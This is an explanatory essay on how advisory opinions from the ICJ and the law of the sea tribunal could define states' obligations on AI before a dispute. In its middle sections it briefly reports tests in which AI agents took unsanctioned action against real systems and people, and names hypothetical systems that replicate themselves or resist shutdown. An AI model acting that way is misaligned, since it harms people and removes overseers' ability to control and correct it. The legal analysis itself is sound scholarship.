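# Advisory opinions as a way to define AI obligations before a dispute arises

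## What an advisory opinion is and what "before a dispute" means

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question that an authorised body has put to it. The proceedings have no claimant or defendant, and the opinion does not bind states as a judgment would. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, gave advisory opinions on nuclear weapons in 1996 and on climate change in 2025. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a separate court in Hamburg, gave one on climate change in 2024. In each case, the judges worked out what states' existing obligations required when applied to nuclear weapons or greenhouse gases, and by their own account they wrote no new rules.

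Governments face a similar uncertainty about artificial intelligence. Few international rules mention AI, and many older rules might apply to it, but it is often unclear which ones do. An advisory opinion could in principle settle some of these questions before an accident or an attack leads to a lawsuit.

### How an opinion differs from a lawsuit

In a contentious case, the Court's term for a lawsuit between states, one state accuses another of breaking the law. Only states can be parties, and the Court can hear the case only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, according to the International Court of Justice's *How the Court Works* (2023). An AI company therefore can't sue or be sued there. States may accept jurisdiction in a special agreement about the one dispute or through a clause in a treaty they joined earlier. The judgment binds only the states in the case.

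No state can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on its own. Five UN organs and 16 agencies can, as the ICJ's *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure* explains, and about 60 per cent of the opinions answer questions from the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Oellers-Frahm's *Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions* (2011) explains that the power to ask is limited to bodies that cannot be parties to a lawsuit so that nobody uses an opinion as a substitute for one. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, by contrast, takes questions directly from states, and received one on the climate emergency from Chile and Colombia in 2023.

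Because advisory proceedings have no parties, the International Court of Justice has the power to answer without any state's consent. It may still decline, as its predecessor did in 1923 because Soviet Russia had not agreed to take part. States submit their views instead of pleading as parties. According to the United Nations, 96 states and 11 international organisations took part in one advisory hearing in 2024. The opinion does not bind even the body that asked for it, as a president of the Court said in a speech, but it can carry considerable legal weight.

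The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has received both a request for an advisory opinion and lawsuits about nuclear weapons. In 1994 the General Assembly asked the Court whether threatening or using them was legal, and the Court answered two years later. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* lists this among the Assembly's notable requests. In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue several nuclear powers for failing to negotiate disarmament. *The Rule of Advice in International Human Rights Law* (Contesse, 2021) notes that the Court dismissed the cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom in 2016 without reaching the merits. The Court found that no dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed. For a dispute to exist, the state sued must have known, or have been bound to know, that the other side positively opposed its view, and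 mere dissatisfaction with its conduct was not enough. A government that wants to establish its neighbours' duties before anything has gone wrong may well fail that test, but the General Assembly does not have to meet it to request an advisory opinion.

Advisory opinions do not always come before a dispute. The Court's opinions on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory (2004) and on the Chagos Archipelago (2019) dealt with old and bitter disputes. The procedure allows a request before a dispute arises, but the requesting body decides whether to make one.

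Some lawyers have doubted that judges should give advisory opinions. The US Supreme Court declared in 1911 that giving them was not an exercise of judicial power under the American constitution. John Bassett Moore, a judge on the ICJ's predecessor, warned that a court would rank below a tribunal of conciliation if those who asked for its advice could freely reject it. The practice took hold anyway, and by April 2021 the ICJ had given 28 opinions and the Inter-American Court 26, by Contesse's count. Most of the ICJ's cases are still lawsuits. In May 2025 its president reported 25 pending cases, of which three were advisory (President of the International Court of Justice, 2025).

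### The rules a court would interpret

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it, and it can apply to technology its drafters had never heard of. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop or stockpile biological weapons. A member that used AI to design such a weapon would break that promise, even though the text does not mention computers.

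Customary international law is unwritten. A customary rule forms when states generally act in a certain way because they accept that the law requires it. Judges therefore look at both what governments do and how they justify it. The rule binds states even if they have signed no treaty, except those that persistently objected while it was forming.

The most important customary rule for AI is the duty to prevent significant harm. A state must stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from seriously harming other states or shared areas such as the high seas. The classic case concerned a smelter in British Columbia whose fumes drifted into the American state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, although a private company ran the plant. Private companies also build most of the leading AI systems, which is why lawyers who work on AI are interested in the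 rule. But the rule developed around air pollution and rivers, so applying it to harm done through software requires a separate argument.

Courts usually apply a standard of due diligence, which measures effort, to judge whether a state has met that duty. A government that licensed a dangerous plant, inspected it and enforced its own rules may have done enough even if the plant explodes, but one that ignored clear warnings has not. The required effort rises with the gravity of the risk and depends on what the state can afford and what scientists know. The ICJ set a high standard for climate change. According to Verfassungsblog's *Once the Lawyers Move In, You Know the Problem Is Serious* (2026), it found that states have stringent duties to protect the climate system and that a breach is an internationally wrongful act, meaning the state must answer for it under international law.

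### What an AI red line is

An AI red line is a behaviour or use of AI that states would prohibit whatever its benefits. The best-known campaign for such limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. They want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

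The organisers distinguish uses (what people do with a system) from behaviours (what the system itself does). Giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons would be a forbidden use, while a system replicating itself without human authorisation would be a forbidden behaviour. The World Economic Forum (2025) draws the same distinction and adds breaking into computer systems to the examples.

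The campaign endorses no particular red line. Its organisers report instead that six areas of risk came up at every workshop they held in the months after the launch:

- mass manipulation, such as AI that persuades or deceives large populations at once
- children's safety, which includes AI-generated sexual abuse material and manipulative contact with minors
- loss of control over systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down
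- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, meaning AI that significantly helps someone to develop or use such weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without further human intervention once activated

The organisers call this "potential convergence". The caution is sensible, because people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favour having some, and the list varies between workshops. The Athens Roundtable, which the campaign counts among its workshops, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). They settled on seven domains. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that one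 of these, human rights and justice, has no counterpart among the six.

Schwab and colleagues also examined laws, guidance and draft bills in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found 127 prohibitions concerning general-purpose AI. Ninety of these target a use and only 24 target a capability. Just one deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with offensive cyber capability. The study excluded defence and national security law, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, the findings make it less likely that a court will find an existing customary ban on the gravest AI risks, because custom requires state practice and the study found little of it.

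Red lines are also hard to reconcile with due diligence. Under a due diligence standard, a court assesses how much a government did in view of the risk, while a red line applies regardless of those efforts. A court could conclude that existing law already forbids a certain use of AI outright, but it could not adopt a prohibition merely because one would be wise.

### Three meanings of "anticipatory"

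Supporters of advisory opinions have long presented them as a way of acting early. In 1924 the American jurist Manley Hudson compared them to preventive medicine and complained that lawyers waited for "ripened conflicts". A century later, *Why ICJ*, a page from Vanuatu's campaign for the climate opinion, called them an instrument of "preventive diplomacy". Contesse uses the term "anticipatory adjudication" for human rights courts' attempts to guide states and national judges in this way.

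A court can act early in three senses: before any court has found a breach, while the conduct is already under way and causing damage; before the conduct occurs; or before the technology exists. Anticipatory interpretation, which states what an existing obligation requires before any court has found a breach of it, needs only the first. The further ahead the judges look, the more they must rely on forecasts.

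The climate requests came before a dispute only in a mild sense. When they went in, greenhouse gases had been doing harm for decades, and Pacific states wanted clarity "in the face of escalating climate harm", as Hearsay's *Between Tempests* puts it. They had no ruling from an international court, although the Dutch Supreme Court had held its government to an emissions-cutting target in 2019. By the time of the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the weapons had existed for half a century and the United States had used them twice in war, so the judges had to look ahead only to the next use. Deep seabed mining is the clearest case of a question that preceded the conduct. In 2010, when the International Seabed Authority asked the law of the sea tribunal's seabed chamber what states owe when they sponsor mining companies, contractors were exploring the ocean floor but nobody was yet mining it commercially.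 The judges in these proceedings never had to rule on a technology that nobody had built.

The AI conduct that a request might cover ranges from events that have already happened to hypothetical ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two leading developers reported that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A question about those events would resemble the climate requests, because the conduct has happened but there is no international ruling on it. If the General Assembly asked what states must do to keep AI from helping a terrorist group build a biological weapon, it would be asking before any such conduct had occurred, as far as the public record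 shows. A system that escapes every human attempt to shut it down remains hypothetical. A single request about "AI red lines" in general would combine these situations, and the judges would have incident reports for some parts of it and only predictions for others.

As of late 2026, no request to any court for an advisory opinion on AI was publicly known, although a very recent filing might not have been reported yet. Four international courts have received such requests on climate change. The latest, from the Pan African Lawyers Union, was pending at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights when judges of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) mentioned it in a separate vote. The ICJ delivered an opinion in 2026, but it was on the right to strike (NUS Centre for International Law, *UN Updates*, 2026). Governments have so far taken AI to other forums. In the summer of 2026,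 the UN convened its member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026), and a new UN scientific panel supplied its first report. In the Americas, the free-expression rapporteur of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has been gathering views on AI and human rights, including *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026) from CELE, a research centre in Buenos Aires. The rapporteur is using the consultation to prepare standards, and it does not involve a request to the Inter-American Court.

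## Who can put a question to the International Court of Justice

Article 96 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask the Court for an advisory opinion on "any legal question". Other UN organs and specialised agencies can ask only if the Assembly has authorised them, and only about legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". A specialised agency is an organisation with its own treaty and member states, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), that works with the UN under an agreement. Article 65 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers, says that the Court "may" answer a legal question from an authorised body, which gives it discretion to decline.

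A government that wants an opinion has to persuade an authorized body to request it, and *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure* notes that some requests begin this way. The Court's registrar then notifies every state entitled to appear, according to the ICJ's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023), so governments that opposed the request can still argue against it before the Court. The law of the sea tribunal has its own rules, which allowed a group of small island states to request an opinion without going through the UN General Assembly.

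### Two requests about the same weapons

The WHO asked the Court about the legality of nuclear weapons in 1993, and the General Assembly did so in 1994. The judges considered both requests in the same hearings. They answered the Assembly's request on 8 July 1996 and refused to answer the WHO's the same day.

The two requests come close to a controlled experiment, which is rare in international law, although their questions differed. The WHO asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would, given the health and environmental effects, breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution. The General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was permitted "in any circumstance".

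The ICJ's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the opinion on the WHO's request, sets three conditions for a question from an agency. The agency must be authorised to ask, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. Nobody disputed the WHO's authorisation, and the Court had already answered a question from it in 1980. Some states objected that the 1993 question was political rather than legal. The judges replied that many international questions have political aspects, and that assessing whether states' conduct meets their obligations is still a court's job. They also considered the motives behind a request irrelevant to jurisdiction.

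The Court rejected the WHO's request because the question fell outside the scope of the organization's activities. The judges reviewed the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution and found that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But none of that work depended on whether using the weapons was lawful, because the injuries would be the same either way.

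The WHO's best argument was that no health service could cope with the effects of even one nuclear weapon, so the only useful response was to prevent its use, and that required clarity about the law. The Court answered that the WHO could take only those preventive measures that fell within its functions. It also pointed out that the WHO's own experts had written in 1987 that it was not for them to outline the political steps. This reply doesn't fully answer the argument, since a clear prohibition might protect people's health by making an attack less likely.

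The Court also had a broader reason, which it called the principle of speciality. A state has a general competence to act, but an international organisation has only the powers its member states gave it for particular purposes, plus any implied powers it needs to do its work. The judges did not think the WHO needed a power to address the legality of weapons in order to protect health. They added that the UN system divides labour among its organisations, and that the use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belong to the UN itself. If an agency only had to show that a weapon could affect its objectives, almost any agency could ask the Court about almost any weapon.

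A majority of the states that voted had approved the WHO's request under the correct procedure, but their votes could not give the organisation a power it lacked under its constitution. The General Assembly had also welcomed the request in its own resolution, which the Court treated only as political support. The Court rejected the request by eleven votes to three, with Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma dissenting.

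The Assembly did not have this problem, because Article 96 attaches no condition about scope to its requests. It also had a long record of declaring the use of nuclear weapons a violation of the Charter and a crime against humanity, as the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat* (2024) notes.

### How two campaigns built their majorities

The nuclear requests grew out of a proposal by Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand magistrate. In 1987 he sent the prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand an open letter urging them to sponsor a UN resolution. *The World Court Project* (Dewes and Green, 1999) recounts that Australia rejected the idea, while New Zealand considered it but would not challenge its Western allies alone. Dewes and Green both helped lead the campaign of that name, so their account is partisan, though detailed.

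An international doctors' association, an international lawyers' association and the International Peace Bureau launched the World Court Project in Geneva in 1992. The doctors concentrated on the WHO and the lawyers on the General Assembly, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026). Some of the health ministers who led the WHO effort belonged to the doctors' association. The request for an advisory opinion gained 22 co-sponsors, who also secured a secret ballot, and the WHO's assembly adopted it in May 1993 by 73 votes to 40, with 10 abstentions.

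Winning the Assembly's support was harder. In 1993 the Non-Aligned Movement, then 110 mostly developing countries, introduced a draft there. Dewes and Green write that the United States, Britain and France sent delegations to many members' capitals and threatened to cut trade and aid. In November, Indonesia, which chaired the movement, announced that it had deferred action. Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear dinosaurs against World Court Project* (1994) also attributes the withdrawal to pressure from the three governments, although it is also sympathetic to the campaign.

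The movement's foreign ministers agreed in June 1994 to try again and to insist on a vote. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* names Indonesia and Malaysia as leaders of this effort, while Dewes and Green credit Zimbabwe and describe Indonesia as reluctant. Campaigners faxed prime ministers in supportive countries to thank them in advance. One South Pacific diplomat had instructions to abstain, but after somebody showed him a letter in which his prime minister promised support, he voted for the resolution and spoke in favour of it.

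On 15 December 1994 opponents narrowly failed to stop the Assembly from acting on the draft, and then narrowly failed to delete the word "urgently" from it. The Assembly adopted resolution 49/75K by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions and 26 states not voting, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994). France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China did not vote. Vanuatu, which later led the climate campaign, abstained.

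Only 42 per cent of the UN's members voted for the General Assembly's request for the nuclear opinion. The request still passed because the Assembly does not count abstentions as votes. Lailach's *The General Assembly's Request for an Advisory Opinion* (1995) quotes the rule. The request received 78 of the 121 votes cast, three short of the two-thirds majority that the Charter requires on "important questions". If the Assembly had applied that threshold, the request would have failed and the Court would not have given the opinion.

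The climate campaign was quieter and won a much larger majority. Law students at the University of the South Pacific started it and lobbied their own governments before looking beyond the region, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu took up the idea and led the diplomacy from 2019 to 2023, according to ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*. More than 130 countries supported the resulting resolution, 77/276, by the count in the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024). It requested an opinion on what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused significant harm.

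The Assembly adopted the resolution on 29 March 2023 without a vote. The United States did not force one, although it said that a judicial process might not help diplomacy, as Verfassungsblog's *A Glimpse into More Equitable International Governance* (2023) reports.

The questions partly explain the difference. The nuclear question challenged a military doctrine that a few powerful states relied on, while the climate question concerned the obligations of every state and accused none by name. *Might or Right*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, suggests that this framing made the consensus possible. A divisive question can also succeed, as in December 2024, when 137 states voted to ask about Israel's obligations to allow humanitarian aid.

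### A proposal that has not yet become a request

Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can block its decisions with a veto. In September 2025 Slovenia's president called on the Assembly to ask the Court what legal limits apply to casting a veto when states are committing genocide or crimes against humanity. More than 67 states discussed the use of the veto that November and called for further action, but EJIL: Talk! found none that had explicitly backed a request to the Court.

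The post proposes four draft questions about what obligations Council members have when they vote in the face of such crimes. None of the questions mentions a particular conflict. According to the post, a simple majority is realistic if the wording stays general. It predicts that the permanent members will resist, and that India and Egypt will worry that an opinion would distract from deeper reform of the Council. Some sympathetic governments might abstain to avoid antagonising a permanent member.

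Campaigners took up the idea again in The Hague in July 2026, at an event for the thirtieth anniversary of the nuclear opinion. Leaders of the World Court Project and of the Pacific students' campaign sent video messages, according to UNA NZ's *30 Years On* (2026). The proposal has a legal argument, draft questions and experienced supporters, but it lacks a government willing to canvass for it for years, as Vanuatu did for the climate opinion. Slovenia may not be that government, since its prime minister used his speech at the Assembly's 2026 session to propose an independent mechanism that would compare the severity of crises with the international response to them, as Fakti.bg's *UN must develop new approach to prevent mass atrocities, Slovenian PM says* reports.

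### Which bodies could ask about AI

The Court has never applied its conditions for agencies to a question about AI. Its reasoning in 1996 suggests that an agency may ask how a rule in its field applies to AI, but that an effect on the agency's work is not enough to let it ask whether a use of AI is lawful.

Earlier requests fit this pattern. In 1955 UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, asked the Court about a tribunal's judgments on complaints against the agency (the ICJ's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the I.L.O* (1955)). The UN's maritime agency obtained an opinion in 1960 on the make-up of its safety committee (vLex's *Advisory Opinion (International Court of Justice)*). The International Labour Organization (ILO) requested the 2026 opinion on the right to strike, which concerned one of its conventions.

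The table applies the same reasoning to five agencies. The questions are illustrations, and no agency is known to have proposed any of them.

| Agency | A question it could probably ask | A question probably outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | Does its convention on discrimination at work cover software that selects job applicants? | May states allow the development of AI that people cannot shut down? |
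| WHO | Must a state report an outbreak under the International Health Regulations if it suspects that someone used AI to design the pathogen? | Is it lawful to use AI to design the pathogen? |
| International Telecommunication Union | Does the duty to avoid harmful interference with other states' radio services apply when an AI system manages the frequencies? | Is an attack by AI agents on another state's power grid an unlawful use of force? |
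| UNESCO | Does its convention against discrimination in education cover AI systems that select students? | May a state give an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons? |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | What must a state check before it certifies an airliner that an AI system flies? | Are autonomous weapons lawful? |

Two of these agencies might be able to go further than the WHO could. In 1996 the judges looked for WHO practice on the legality of nuclear weapons and found none. UNESCO has some practice on what AI should not do. Its member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021 that opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. If UNESCO asked whether existing law forbids those uses, it could argue that the question arises from this work. But the recommendation does not bind states, and the judges might hold that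 drafting ethical standards is different from addressing legality.

The civil aviation agency's founding treaty prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The agency could ask the Court what that rule requires of a state whose air defences can fire without a human decision. The WHO's constitution had no comparable rule about weapons. However, the Court said in general terms that questions about the use of force lie outside the competence of the specialised agencies, and it might well say so again.

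A question about AI red lines in general would fall outside every agency's mandate. None of the five mandates covers loss of control over an AI system, and autonomous weapons and AI-assisted biological weapons raise the armament issues that the Court reserved for the UN. The Economic and Social Council, a UN organ whose work includes human rights, is also authorised to ask. It might be able to ask about mass manipulation or children's safety, but the same limit on scope would apply to a question about weapons.

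That leaves the General Assembly and the Security Council, which can ask any legal question. In the Security Council, a permanent member that opposed a request would probably try to veto it. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, are both permanent members. Supporters could argue that a request is a procedural decision, which cannot be vetoed, but they would first have to persuade the Council.

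No state has a veto in the General Assembly. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in recent years, so the subject would not be new. Opponents of a request could still press individual governments to withdraw their support, as happened in 1993, and a country that depends on American or Chinese chips and AI models might find that pressure hard to resist.

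## How small states reached the law of the sea tribunal, and what it answered

A coalition of small states can avoid that kind of pressure if a court will take questions from a body the coalition set up. On 31 October 2021, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu, two island countries with little more than 100,000 people between them, concluded a treaty creating the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. Mayer's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes the commission's main function as requesting advisory opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

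Island governments had already tried other routes. In 2002, Tuvalu considered suing the United States and Australia over climate change but dropped the plan after a change of government (Fitzmaurice and Rydberg 2023, *Using International Law to Address the Effects of Climate Change*). In 2011, Palau and the Marshall Islands wanted the General Assembly to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, but their effort never reached formal negotiations.

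The new commission needed far less support than the nuclear request, which had gone to the ICJ with 78 votes. Any member of the Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group, may join the commission. In August 2022 the leaders of Antigua and Barbuda, Tuvalu and Palau met online, and all three voted to ask the tribunal in Hamburg for an opinion. Six states had joined by the time the commission filed its request that December, according to ITLOS's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024), and three more joined later.

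A small group of states can also control its question more easily. Vanuatu, a member of the commission, was seeking support for its ICJ request at the same time and had to reword its questions to meet other governments' concerns. Lando suggests in *Three Goals of States as They Seek Advisory Opinions from ITLOS* that the commission may have gone to the tribunal partly to avoid such bargaining.

### The rule that let them in

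The tribunal interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty of 1982 on the use and protection of the oceans. Article 138 of the tribunal's Rules sets three conditions for an advisory opinion:

- an international agreement "related to the purposes of the Convention" specifically provides for such a request
- a body that the agreement authorises sends the request
- the question is a legal one

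Article 138 sets no minimum number of parties to the agreement, and Lando notes that two states are enough. The island states drafted their treaty to fit this article. The treaty names the tribunal, cites Article 138 and authorises the commission to request an opinion on any legal question within the scope of the Convention.

The tribunal's power to answer is less clear. The Convention gives an advisory role to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of the tribunal's judges that deals with deep seabed mining, but never mentions advisory opinions by the full tribunal. The judges wrote Article 138 themselves when they adopted their Rules, and a court cannot normally give itself new powers that way.

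The tribunal first dealt with this objection in its 2015 opinion for the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, a West African organisation that had asked about states' duties and liability when ships flying their flags fish illegally. The judges relied on Article 21 of the tribunal's Statute, an annex to the Convention. Article 21 extends the tribunal's jurisdiction to "all matters" for which another agreement specifically provides, and the judges held that these could include advisory opinions. On this reading, Article 21 and the other agreement together create the power to give such opinions, and Article 138 only lists the conditions for using it.

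One word is weak support for the tribunal's power to give advisory opinions, since the drafters stated that power explicitly when they gave it to the chamber. In 2024 the tribunal repeated its reasoning and added that most of the Convention's parties had supported it. Mayer replies that majority support doesn't address the objections of the states that disagree. The tribunal had better evidence in a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, which governments adopted by consensus in June 2023. That treaty allows its members' conference to ask the tribunal for an opinion, so the governments that negotiated it were relying on a power that critics say doesn't exist.

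Some states also argued that the tribunal should decline because countries outside the commission had not consented. The judges answered that those countries' consent was irrelevant, since an opinion serves to guide the body that asked for it. Mayer finds this unconvincing. The commission exists to request opinions and its members emit little, so he asks which of its own activities an opinion could guide. The request was really about the duties of large polluters. The criticism is fair, but it would also apply to some General Assembly requests, such as the nuclear weapons question, since most of the states that voted for it had no such weapons.

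### Why greenhouse gases count as marine pollution

The tribunal's 21 judges gave their opinion unanimously on 21 May 2024, seventeen months after the request. They first had to decide whether the Convention applied, because its text does not mention climate change or greenhouse gases. Some states argued that the judges would be legislating if they treated these gases as marine pollution.

The Convention defines marine pollution by three elements rather than by a list of pollutants. There must be a substance or energy, people must introduce it into the marine environment directly or indirectly, and it must harm or be likely to harm such things as marine life, human health or fishing. The judges found that greenhouse gas emissions met this definition, although its drafters did not have them in mind. Carbon dioxide is a substance, and the sea absorbs it. Greenhouse gases also trap heat, which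 is a form of energy, and the ocean stores most of it. The resulting warming and acidification damage marine life.

The judges then turned to Article 194, which sets out three main duties. One is to protect fragile ecosystems and the habitats of threatened species. The other two deal directly with pollution. The article's first paragraph requires states to take all measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from any source, using the best practicable means they have and in accordance with their capabilities. The second requires them to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not cause pollution damage to other states, and that pollution does not spread beyond their own waters. Both paragraphs cover private companies as well as governments.

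ITLOS held that courts and governments must determine objectively which measures are necessary, taking account of science, international rules and the state's means, so a state cannot just declare its own measures sufficient. Complying with the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, is not enough by itself. But the duty does not require a state to stop all emissions at once, and a state does not breach it merely because pollution occurs.

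The judges said due diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), the state must also require an environmental impact assessment for any planned activity, public or private, that may cause substantial marine pollution through emissions.

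The judges called the standard "stringent" because the harm is foreseeable, severe and partly irreversible. The standard can be even stricter when pollution crosses borders. Richer states must do more than poorer ones, though every state must do what it can. States must also take precautions when the evidence is incomplete. The judges found support for this in the Convention's definition of pollution, which includes harm that is only likely.

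Mayer complains that the tribunal never explained what "stringent" means in practice. It treated the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C as particularly relevant but did not require states to act consistently with it. It also did not say whether a state breaches its duty if it lacks an item on the tribunal's list, such as legislation. Mayer points out that a government might run an ambitious climate policy by executive action alone, while nearly every government already carries out some impact assessments. He would have courts weigh the items together as signs of diligence. That seems sensible, but a government would be unsure before a lawsuit whether it had done enough.

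The tribunal also left open what a state owes after it breaches these duties, because the commission had asked only about obligations. It did not decide whether a country keeps its maritime zones when rising seas move its coastline. Both questions could matter greatly to island states, and Mayer notes that the commission is free to ask again.

### Duties for an industry that had not started

In 2024, the judges took much of their account of due diligence from an opinion the Seabed Disputes Chamber gave in 2011, before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially.

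The Convention gives the International Seabed Authority control of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A private company may explore or mine there only if a state sponsors it. In 2008 the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsored a company's application to explore for polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal-bearing rock on the ocean floor. It then became concerned about what it might have to pay if something went wrong. Nauru argued that a country generally risks only what it already has on land, such as its own environment, but that a developing country might be liable for more than it owned if the damage happened at sea.

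In March 2010 Nauru proposed a set of specific questions for the chamber. The Authority's council did not adopt them. According to ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011), it settled instead on three more abstract ones, without a vote:

1. What duties does a sponsoring state have?
2. How far is it liable if the company breaks the rules?
3. What measures must it take to fulfil its responsibility?

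The chamber answered unanimously within nine months of the request. Nobody could dispute its power to do so, because the Convention requires the chamber to give opinions to the Authority's council.

The central provision, Article 139, gives states the "responsibility to ensure" that companies follow the Convention's rules on seabed activities. According to *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019), it covers companies that have the state's nationality or that the state or its nationals effectively control. The chamber held that a sponsoring state must make the best possible efforts to secure compliance, including by taking precautions, but does not have to guarantee it.

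The chamber also called due diligence a "variable concept". Riskier activities demand more of it, and measures that are good enough today may not be once scientific or technological knowledge advances, so a state cannot meet its duty by passing a law once. For any fast-moving technology, this means judges can define a duty early without locking in that year's safety measures. But a sponsoring state that reads the opinion years later must work out for itself what the duty now requires.

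The chamber made no general allowance for developing countries. It set the highest standards of due diligence for all sponsors, rich or poor, as Poisel (2012) explains in *Deep Seabed Mining*. If poorer sponsors could apply weaker rules, companies would have a reason to seek them out. An AI developer might choose a lenient country for the same reason. The 2024 opinion, by contrast, allows states with fewer resources to do less about emissions, and it is not obvious which approach a court would take to AI.

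The chamber already had rules for seabed mining, however, even though it was looking ahead to a future industry. The Convention had a whole part on seabed activities, the Authority had adopted regulations on exploration, and a sponsorship system connected each company to a state. Judges asked about AI systems that escape human control would have none of this and would have to start from general duties, as the tribunal did with greenhouse gases.

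### Which AI questions would fit

Two coastal states could conclude a treaty on AI at sea and authorise a small commission to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion. No such treaty is publicly known. Under Article 138, the treaty would have to relate to the purposes of the Law of the Sea Convention, which include communication, the peaceful use of the oceans and the protection of marine life. Lando considers this test fairly easy to meet. The tribunal also requires a "sufficient connection" between the question and the new treaty's purpose.

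Autonomous ships would probably qualify. The Convention requires a state to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of every ship flying its flag. A commission could ask whether a cargo ship with nobody on board can meet that rule if an AI system steers it and a person on land supervises. It could also ask what a state must check before allowing an AI system to navigate an oil tanker. Article 196 would help because it requires states to control marine pollution from technologies under their jurisdiction or control. The judges mentioned this article in 2024 when discussing geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate or the sea, but they have not applied it to software.

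Submarines and "other underwater vehicles" must surface and show their flag in another state's territorial sea, the belt of water along its coast. A commission could also ask whether this rule covers uncrewed drones, and what precautions a state must take if a drone's software might steer it into those waters without an order.

The Convention also requires each state to make it a crime for its ships, or people under its jurisdiction, to break a submarine cable beneath the high seas deliberately or through culpable negligence. These cables carry most of the world's intercontinental data. The drafters assumed a human offender. A useful question would be whether a state's criminal law must cover a company whose AI-operated drone cuts a cable that nobody told it to cut. The rule would be harder to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a cable operator's computers on land, especially if the cable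 itself stays intact.

Such questions are best asked before an incident. If a cable has already failed and one government blames another, a request from two of the victim's allies may look like a lawsuit the accused state never agreed to. Lando warns that states could abuse Article 138 in this way. In 2024 the tribunal noted that it knew of no legal dispute between the commission's members and other states that would require those states' consent. A coalition worried about AI could no longer say there was no such dispute after the first serious accident.

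A request that covered military uses would meet more resistance. The Convention's environmental rules exempt warships, and a state may refuse to have a court settle disputes about its military activities. That refusal applies to lawsuits, not advisory opinions, but a government with naval drones would surely argue that the request was a way around the refusal.

The United States, where many leading AI developers are based, has never joined the Convention, which is another difficulty. China has joined. The tribunal's interpretation of the treaty could still matter to the United States, because it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law.

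Questions about AI in general would not fit, because a treaty about AI-designed pathogens, mass manipulation or systems that resist shutdown has no real link to the purposes of the Convention. Adding a sentence about the sea would hardly create one. Even if the tribunal admitted the request, its answer would probably be narrower than the sponsors wanted. In 2024 some participants invited it to determine states' duties under the climate treaties, but it addressed only duties under the Convention and used the other treaties to help interpret those duties.

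The 2024 opinion may already affect AI in a modest way. If a company plans a data centre with its own gas-fired power station, the emissions could be large enough to require an impact assessment. This requirement depends on the emissions and not on what the AI system does, so an aluminium smelter with the same emissions would need an assessment too.

### What a coalition would need elsewhere

Two states cannot get an advisory opinion from the ICJ by setting up a commission by treaty, because the UN Charter would not authorise that commission to request one. A coalition with a general question about AI would in practice need a majority in the General Assembly.

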